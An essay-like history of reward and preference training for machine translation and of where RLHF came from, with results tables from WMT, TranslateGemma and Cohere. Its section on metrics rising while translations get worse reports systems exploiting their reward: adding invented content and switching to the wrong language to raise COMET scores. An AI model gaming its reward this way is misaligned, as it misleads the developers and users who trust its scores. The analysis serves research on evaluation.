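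The first part depends only on the difference, so the model could also lower it by making both translations less probable, as long as the rejected one fell faster. The second part prevents this by rewarding a higher probability for the preferred translation, as supervised training does. A related method, direct preference optimisation, compares each probability with that under a frozen copy of the original model. Contrastive preference optimisation leaves out this copy, which saves memory and computation.

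Xu and colleagues applied the method to ALMA, a translation model with 13 billion weights. For each source sentence, they used reference-free metrics to score a human reference translation, a translation by GPT-4 and one by ALMA itself. The highest-scoring translation became the preferred example and the lowest-scoring became the rejected one, even if it was the human reference.

*Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2024) gives these scores on WMT's 2023 test from XCOMET, one of the metrics that had chosen the training pairs:

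| Translations into English | From German | From Chinese | From Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human references | 84.23 | 83.51 | 83.60 |
| ALMA before | 85.07 | 90.73 | 86.94 |
| ALMA after | 86.62 | 92.36 | 88.75 |

XCOMET scored ALMA's translations above the human references even before this training. The references may have been poor, but the metric may also have given higher scores to the kind of text that translation models write. Higher scores from the same metric cannot show which explanation is right.

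### When the metric rises and translations get worse

He et al. found that training a translation system to maximise a metric could make its translations worse. When they used a version of COMET as the reward, its scores kept rising, but scores on BLEURT, another learned metric, eventually fell in three of four settings.

They then read the translations to find out what had gone wrong. COMET gave the correct translation of one Chinese heading, "The rule of drinking Red Label Whisky:", a score of 2.84. The score rose to 5.60 when the system added five invented rules, such as "Never drink alone". A translation into German instead of English scored 4.58. Such errors were rare at first, but those that scored well became training examples for the next round, so they became more common.

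To address this, the researchers checked every translation against two rules. A translation failed if its length was out of proportion to the source or if a language identification program classified it as the wrong language. Failed translations received a reward of minus infinity, so the system never trained on them. The table gives the average scores of NLLB, a multilingual translation model, for translation between English and Ukrainian and between Ukrainian and Czech.

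| Training | COMET | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 71.2 | 59.4 |
| With the metric as reward | 73.6 | 41.4 |
| With the metric and the two rules | 79.3 | 65.9 |

In the second row, the COMET score rose while BLEURT fell by 18 points. The version of COMET that produced this score uses reference translations and was not the one used as the reward. He and colleagues found many translations in the wrong language and suggested that both COMET versions overlooked them. If they had evaluated the system only with COMET, they would have reported an improvement.

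Professional translators then compared a Llama 2 model's translations between English and Chinese before and after training with the rules. They judged the new translation better or equally good in 92.5 percent of cases into Chinese and 87.3 percent into English. Because these figures include ties, they are better evidence that the training did little harm than that it often helped.

The rules catch only errors that someone has already noticed and that a program can detect. They would miss an invented detail that hardly changes a translation's length, and language identification is unreliable for languages with very little text. Two years later, *Mending the Holes* (2026) was still addressing systems that exploit their rewards in multilingual translation. OpenAI had seen the same pattern in its over-optimised summaries, but it could ask its labellers to judge the results, while translation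 researchers often relied on another metric.

### Metrics that train and judge the same system

Evaluating with a different metric is only a partial safeguard, because most learned metrics were trained on the same WMT ratings and may share the same faults. *Adding Chocolate to Mint* (2025) calls the problem metric interference. It occurs when the same metric, or a closely related one, is used both to develop a system and to evaluate it. The system's translations then partly reflect the metric's errors, so the metric's scores are a less reliable guide to what people would think.

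The paper measures the correlation between different metrics' scores for English–Chinese translations, where 1 means an identical ranking. The reference-free versions of COMET and MetricX have a correlation of 0.62, although different companies developed them. Reference-free COMET and BLEU have a correlation of only 0.34. Evaluating with MetricX after training on COMET is therefore not a fully independent test.

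*CRPO* (2025) describes a method for choosing preference pairs for training, using XCOMET and a large version of CometKiwi. For a fair comparison, it also reports scores from two metrics not used in training, COMET-22 and an earlier CometKiwi, but both belong to the same family as the training metrics.

WMT's 2025 evaluation began with an automatic ranking, which for most languages was based on three learned metrics and two language models acting as judges. The organisers warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) that this ranking might favour systems that use metrics to choose among their own candidate translations, and said that the later human evaluation would be more reliable.

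Tencent's Shy-hunyuan-MT, a model with 7 billion weights, came first in the automatic ranking for every evaluated language pair except English–Bhojpuri. Its rewards had come from a larger version of XCOMET, one of the metrics in the ranking, and from a language model using the same kind of scoring instructions as the ranking's two judges. Human annotators placed it lower for most language pairs. These are some of its results, with a range where the differences between neighbouring systems were not significant:

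| Language pair | Automatic rank | Human rank |
|---|---|---|
| English–Korean | 1 | 1–3 |
| English–Russian | 1 | 2 |
| English–Icelandic | 1 | 5 |
| English–Japanese | 1 | 8–12 |
| English–Egyptian Arabic | 1 | 11–16 |

Its human score for Egyptian Arabic was 3.2 out of 100, compared with 77.0 for GPT-4.1. Kocmi and colleagues note that systems often wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian, and that reference-free metrics are usually not given the target language. They say the rewards may explain the difference between the two rankings.

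Although the metrics exaggerated its quality, Shy-hunyuan-MT was still the best system in the category for open models with at most 20 billion weights, and led that category for ten language pairs. The human evaluation does not show how good the system would have been without training on those metrics.

### Human evaluation of current systems

Many developers now train translation systems on preferences or rewards. In WMT's 2025 list of submissions, 13 systems used some form of preference training and two more used reinforcement learning. Nine teams also used reference-free metrics outside training, for example to choose among a system's candidate translations. The automatic ranking decided which systems went on to human evaluation, so a system tuned to the metrics had a better chance of reaching it.

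Google evaluated TranslateGemma with automatic metrics and professional translators. It had already used MetricX to help select the source texts, to pick the best of 128 candidate translations for the supervised training data, and as a reward. In the evaluation of the finished models, MetricX scores improved in all 55 language pairs. Scores on COMET-22, which was not used in the reinforcement learning, also improved on average. The translators marked errors in ten language pairs. The table gives the resulting MQM scores, where lower is better, and the models' sizes in billions of weights.

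| Language pair | Gemma 3 (27) | TranslateGemma (27) | TranslateGemma (12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–Italian | 2.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| English–German | 2.2 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| English–Marathi | 4.7 | 3.1 | 4.6 |
| English–Korean | 3.8 | 3.1 | 4.6 |
| English–Swahili | 5.2 | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| Czech–Ukrainian | 6.3 | 5.3 | 8.5 |
| English–Chinese | 7.4 | 6.3 | 8.4 |
| English–Serbian | 10.4 | 8.7 | 15.8 |
| Czech–German | 10.2 | 10.3 | 11.4 |
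| Japanese–English | 11.6 | 13.4 | 15.7 |

The larger TranslateGemma translated better than Gemma 3 in seven language pairs, about equally well in the two with German as the target, and worse from Japanese to English, where it mistranslated more names. This is good evidence that Google's training improved translation, but the comparison covers supervised training and reinforcement learning together, so it does not show how much the rewards contributed.

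The results for the smaller model are less favourable. Both MetricX and COMET-22 scored it above the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, yet the translators found it worse in seven of the ten language pairs. The metric scores and the translators' ratings were based on different texts, and the metric averages covered many more languages, which may explain part of the disagreement. Still, a developer relying on the metrics could have concluded that the smaller model was better than the larger one.

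Some developers have begun to replace learned metrics with general language models that receive instructions for judging translations. Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues (2026), in *North Small Translate*, describe how Cohere trained a model in five steps and measured its quality after each one with such a judge:

| Step | Quality (%) |
|---|---|
| General supervised training | 71.3 |
| Supervised training on translation | 76.2 |
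| Preference training | 80.1 |
| Reinforcement learning with a language model as judge | 80.0 |
| Brief further preference training | 81.8 |

Cohere made preference pairs by having its model translate a text, a second model mark the errors and a third correct them. The corrected translation became the preferred one and the uncorrected translation the rejected one. This step raised quality by 3.9 points. Reinforcement learning made translations more faithful to the source but worse in a few languages with little training text, which Cohere attributes to the judge's weakness in those languages. Cohere needed the final step partly to repair this damage. Since the scores also come from a language model, they do not show whether people would notice the same changes.

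WMT's 2026 comparison of metrics with human ratings, reported in Tencent's *Hy-MT3* (2026), gives some support to the move to language models. The best language model judges scored about 0.83 for agreement with people. COMET-22 scored 0.74 and the largest XCOMET 0.68, while chrF, which only compares character sequences with a reference, scored 0.75. COMET-22 was slightly better than chrF at judging individual passages but worse at ranking whole systems. One possible reason is that many of the systems had trained on COMET or its relatives, which would make their COMET scores less informative.

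Tencent also compared its own language model judge with ten professional annotators. The annotators' scores for the same translation had an average standard deviation of 15.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 3.3 points when the judge scored it ten times. The judge's greater consistency is useful in training, but the judge could be making the same mistake each time. When choosing between two translations, the judge agreed with a standard set by experts in 59.9 percent of cases, and the average annotator did so in 54.7 percent.

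### Paid annotators and actual users

Unlike most users of a translation, WMT's annotators know both languages. They also have instructions and time, which eBay's shoppers lacked. The ratings that trained COMET and MetricX therefore probably measure accuracy much better than eBay's star ratings did.

Annotators are paid to examine translations they have no use for themselves. They can tell whether a product title is correct, but not whether it contains the words shoppers search for. A metric trained on their scores lacks that information too, however many translations it rates.

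Marking errors also gives no credit for exceptionally good writing. Literary texts received the highest scores in WMT's 2025 evaluation, which surprised the organisers. They suggested that these texts were easier, but also that annotators may give high scores to error-free translations that fail to convey an author's voice or give readers pleasure. In a separate analysis of Serbian, a researcher marked especially natural, idiomatic passages as well as errors. These passages made up 5.7 percent of the words in GemTrans's translations, the highest share of any system, compared with 4.2 percent in the human translation. The official evaluation had ranked GemTrans eighth or ninth.

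There are also few annotators. In the WMT findings, Kocmi and colleagues list two for English–Ukrainian and three for Egyptian Arabic, although millions of people speak these languages. Even with 40 annotators for English–Japanese, the correlation between their scores was only 0.28. A metric trained on such ratings reflects the average standards of a small group, and developers may then apply it to users with different needs.

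Users of some languages get very little from these metrics. WMT left learned metrics out of its automatic rankings for Bhojpuri and Maasai because nobody had shown that they were reliable for these languages. In 2017, Nguyen and colleagues had hoped that ratings would help languages with few reference translations. Reference-free metrics still depend on human ratings, which are scarce for many of the same languages.

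## What chatbot training took from this work

Before releasing ChatGPT in late 2022, OpenAI tested its training method on an earlier model, InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes three steps. First, hired labellers wrote answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them from about 13,000 examples. Labellers then ranked alternative answers to about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a reward model on the rankings. Finally, the researchers used PPO to train the language model to score well on the reward model. Labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

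Researchers working on translation and summarisation had already used a version of each step, but OpenAI did not necessarily learn the steps from them. The main papers' citations, authors and stated aims suggest that most of the method came from research on agents, which are programs that act in games or simulated environments.

### Two papers in the summer of 2017

In June 2017, Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, which describes a method for teaching agents goals that are hard to specify. Their example is a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. People can recognise success, but a simple formula for it may reward behaviour that nobody wants. The researchers linked this difficulty to concerns that AI systems might pursue objectives that conflict with human values.

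Their method ran three processes at the same time. An agent acted in a game or simulation, a person compared pairs of one- to two-second video clips of its behaviour, and a reward model learned to predict the person's choices. The agent trained on the predicted rewards and produced new behaviour for the person to compare. The reward model gave a reward to each moment of a clip, and the total was the clip's score in the Bradley–Terry formula.

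If the totals are 2 and 1, the formula gives the first clip a 0.73 probability of being preferred. To allow for mistakes, the researchers assumed that people answer at random 10 percent of the time, which lowers the prediction to 0.71. The prediction cannot exceed 0.95, however large the difference in rewards.

On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained on 700 human comparisons, without seeing the true reward, performed nearly as well as agents trained on it. On seven Atari games, agents trained on 5,500 comparisons learned substantially in most cases but failed to finish the first level of Qbert. The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task with no ready-made reward, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time.

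Nguyen and colleagues published their translation experiments in July, with the phrase "reinforcement learning from human feedback" in the first sentence of the abstract. They were mainly concerned with cost and used only simulated ratings, whereas Christiano and colleagues used both simulated and human judgements. The translation system needed a score for every translation it sampled, and its critic predicted that score only to reduce noise. Christiano and colleagues' reward model replaced the person most of the time, so people had to judge less than 1 percent of the agent's behaviour.

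Neither paper cites the other, which is unsurprising because they were published a month apart. But Christiano and colleagues cite no translation research, although the Heidelberg group had been publishing on the subject since 2015. The language research they do cite includes a 2012 study of dialogue control and a 2016 study of language games. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier work on agents that learn from people, including a 2011 study of an artificial limb controller that Christiano and colleagues also cite. Both teams used advantage actor-critic, the 2016 algorithm for games and mazes, although Christiano and colleagues used it only for Atari games.

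In his 2019 essay, Stefan Riezler of Heidelberg University wrote that earlier work, including that of Christiano and colleagues, used human knowledge to make learning faster. His group was instead interested in cases where human feedback was the only reward available, such as adapting a translation system to a particular user.

In the research on agents, the robot that learned backflips also had no reward apart from human feedback. The two groups of researchers differed more clearly in whose judgements they wanted. Christiano and colleagues gave contractors one or two sentences of instructions and chose which clips to show them. Riezler had in mind people using a translation service, who see one translation, may not bother to rate it, and have their own idea of what is good. InstructGPT was closer to Christiano's approach. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors after a screening test, and Ouyang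 and colleagues acknowledge that the model reflects the preferences of a specific group of people.

### What the later papers cite

By 2018 translation researchers were borrowing from the work on agents. In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, the Heidelberg researchers say they follow Christiano and colleagues in fitting a Bradley–Terry model to people's choices. They had to adapt the method because their reward model gave each translation a single score instead of adding up rewards for each moment. They also collected all their judgements before training, whereas the agents' reward model kept learning from new comparisons.

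The Heidelberg researchers also asked how reliable human feedback was and how its reliability affected the system trained on it. They said the earlier studies had not examined this systematically. They found that ratings were about as reliable as comparisons and produced a better reward model, which might have mattered to OpenAI.

A year later, OpenAI applied the method used to train agents to language models. Ziegler and colleagues say they follow Christiano and colleagues in asking people to choose between outputs. They mention Nguyen's simulated ratings and the Heidelberg rating study only as earlier examples of reinforcement learning in language tasks. They write in their introduction that modern neural networks had learned rewards from people only in "relatively simple simulated environments", although networks had also done so for translation in the Heidelberg study, which they cite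 on the same page.

OpenAI preferred comparisons for its own reasons. When its researchers tried ratings from 1 to 10, two good labellers often ranked outputs similarly but gave them different numbers. Standardising each person's ratings, as the Heidelberg researchers did, could have corrected these differences, but not the drift in labellers' standards during training. Stiennon and colleagues later cited a study of dialogue evaluation to support their choice of comparisons, but did not cite the Heidelberg rating study.

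Stiennon and colleagues list other fields in which researchers had used human feedback as a reward: dialogue, translation, semantic parsing, story generation, review generation and the selection of evidence for answers. They cite the eBay study and the 2016 actor-critic paper by Bahdanau and colleagues for translation, and the study in which people checked the interpretation of map questions for semantic parsing.

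Some of these citations are misleading. Bahdanau and colleagues used BLEU as their reward, and Stiennon and colleagues also correctly cite them for this. The eBay researchers did use human feedback, but their attempt to learn from star ratings failed. The review-generation system, according to Ziegler and colleagues, learned what coherent writing looks like from existing text, so it is also a poor example of learning from people's judgements.

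Ouyang and colleagues repeated the list in 2022 with the same citations, including the one to Bahdanau. They write that the method was "originally developed" for simulated robots and Atari games, and that OpenAI and others later applied it to summarisation, in work that was "in turn influenced by" the studies on the list. Two years earlier, Stiennon and colleagues had said only that human feedback had "also been used" in these fields. Ouyang and colleagues do not say what the influence was, and they credit their own method to the OpenAI papers of 2019 and 2020.

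Some ideas from translation may have reached OpenAI through research on summarisation. Stiennon and colleagues say they follow both Ziegler's paper and the 2019 study of news summaries by Böhm and colleagues. Three of that study's researchers had earlier tested their APRIL program against Heidelberg's pairwise method. But Ziegler's team had developed its own reward model at the same time as Böhm's, and Stiennon and colleagues describe Ziegler's work as the closest to theirs.

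### Shared ideas and separate origins

The table compares the sources that OpenAI's researchers name for parts of their method with similar work on language tasks.

| Part of the method | Source OpenAI's researchers name | Similar work on language tasks |
|---|---|---|
| People choose between outputs | Christiano and colleagues | APRIL's comparisons of summaries (2018) |
| A model learns to predict the choices | Christiano and colleagues, and research on ranking search results | SPoT's ranker (2001) and the Heidelberg reward models (2018) |
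| PPO adjusts the language model | Schulman and colleagues (2017) | Other policy gradient methods, such as MIXER (2015) |
| A penalty limits changes to the model | Jaques and colleagues (2017 and 2019) | Jaques and colleagues' own work on dialogue (2019) |
| Training starts from a large language model | OpenAI's GPT models | Networks first trained on reference translations |

The right-hand column suggests that chatbot training continued earlier language research. Translation systems were already learning from single scores in 2015, and by 2018 the Heidelberg group had added a reward model trained on human judgements. Translation researchers had also studied the effects of unreliable ratings.

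The motives also partly overlapped. Ziegler and colleagues wanted to help with language tasks that had too few good examples to imitate and for which automatic scores were a poor substitute for human judgement. Translation researchers had given much the same reasons.

But similar ideas can arise separately, and the middle column mostly points to research on agents. Authorship provides further evidence. Paul Christiano co-wrote the 2017 paper and OpenAI's papers of 2019, 2020 and 2022. Dario Amodei and Tom Brown worked on the 2017 and 2019 papers, and Jan Leike on those of 2017 and 2022. None of the main translation researchers from Heidelberg or Maryland co-wrote any of the four.

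Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI also studied language with future methods of supervising AI in mind. They argue that people express complex information about their values in words, and that these methods will require people and machines to communicate. One such method is debate, in which AI systems argue with each other to help a person judge their answers. Summarising Reddit posts was a step towards these methods as well as a useful task in itself.

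Language research contributed one important part of the method, the penalty for moving too far from the original model. Stiennon and colleagues credit it to a 2019 study by Jaques and colleagues of dialogue systems that learned from signs of what people liked. Ziegler and colleagues cite this study and Jaques's earlier work on music. OpenAI therefore drew on language research as well as work on agents, though this part did not come from translation.

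Large language models, which were also absent from the 2017 method for agents, made a great difference. The translation systems had each learned one task from reference translations, while InstructGPT started from a model that could already attempt many tasks. Of the prompts used to train its reward model, 45.6 percent were requests to generate text, 12.4 percent were open questions, 11.2 percent were requests for ideas and 4.2 percent were requests for summaries. Translation was not a separate category.

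The training made InstructGPT worse at a standard French–English translation test, among other tasks. OpenAI's researchers greatly reduced these losses by combining the PPO updates with updates that made text from GPT-3's original training data more probable. Earlier researchers had mixed supervised training with rewards for the image captioner and eBay's network, but the similarity does not show that OpenAI got the idea from them.

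The available evidence suggests that the translation studies were mainly precedents and that the method came directly from the work on agents, although OpenAI's researchers may have learned more from the translation papers than they recorded. Stiennon and colleagues list machine translation among the possible future uses of their method. Translation developers have since adopted preference training and reward models, so methods from chatbot training are now common in translation, where researchers had tried similar ideas before chatbots.

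### Where histories of RLHF begin

Histories written after ChatGPT usually start with agents. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) writes that RLHF emerged mainly as a way to solve problems that are hard to specify, often in the control of agents. The book's introduction lists early breakthroughs in deep reinforcement learning, summarisation, following instructions, answering questions from web pages and "alignment", but none in translation.

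The book's history chapter, previewed online as Manning's *A Tiny History of RLHF*, covers reinforcement learning on preferences up to 2018, language models from 2019 to 2022, and the ChatGPT era since then. Lambert says the chapter deliberately concentrates on recent work that led to ChatGPT and is not a comprehensive review. Starting with agents is reasonable for that purpose, but it doesn't imply that nobody had trained language systems on human feedback before 2019.

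Other accounts date the current algorithm to 2019, also with some justification, because Ziegler and colleagues combined a pretrained language model, a reward model, PPO and the penalty for drifting in a paper that year. InstructGPT then applied the same combination to a much wider range of tasks.

Research on agents had also used human preferences before the 2017 paper. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), a survey, describes the paper as extending earlier preference-based methods to work with deep neural networks. Christiano and colleagues say much the same. They followed the basic approach that Akrour and colleagues had published in 2012 and 2014, and took their way of asking for comparisons largely from a 2012 study by Wilson and colleagues. One of Akrour's algorithms was called APRIL, six years before the summarisation program of the same name.

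Christiano and colleagues said their contribution was making the approach work on much harder tasks at an affordable cost. Earlier methods had relied on hand-designed features and handled much simpler tasks. They estimated that 5,000 comparisons for an Atari game would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, and the computing about $25.

If RLHF means any training on a reward derived from human judgements, its use in language systems dates back at least to ELVIS, a system from 2000 that read email over the telephone. Christiano and colleagues do not cite the work on ELVIS.
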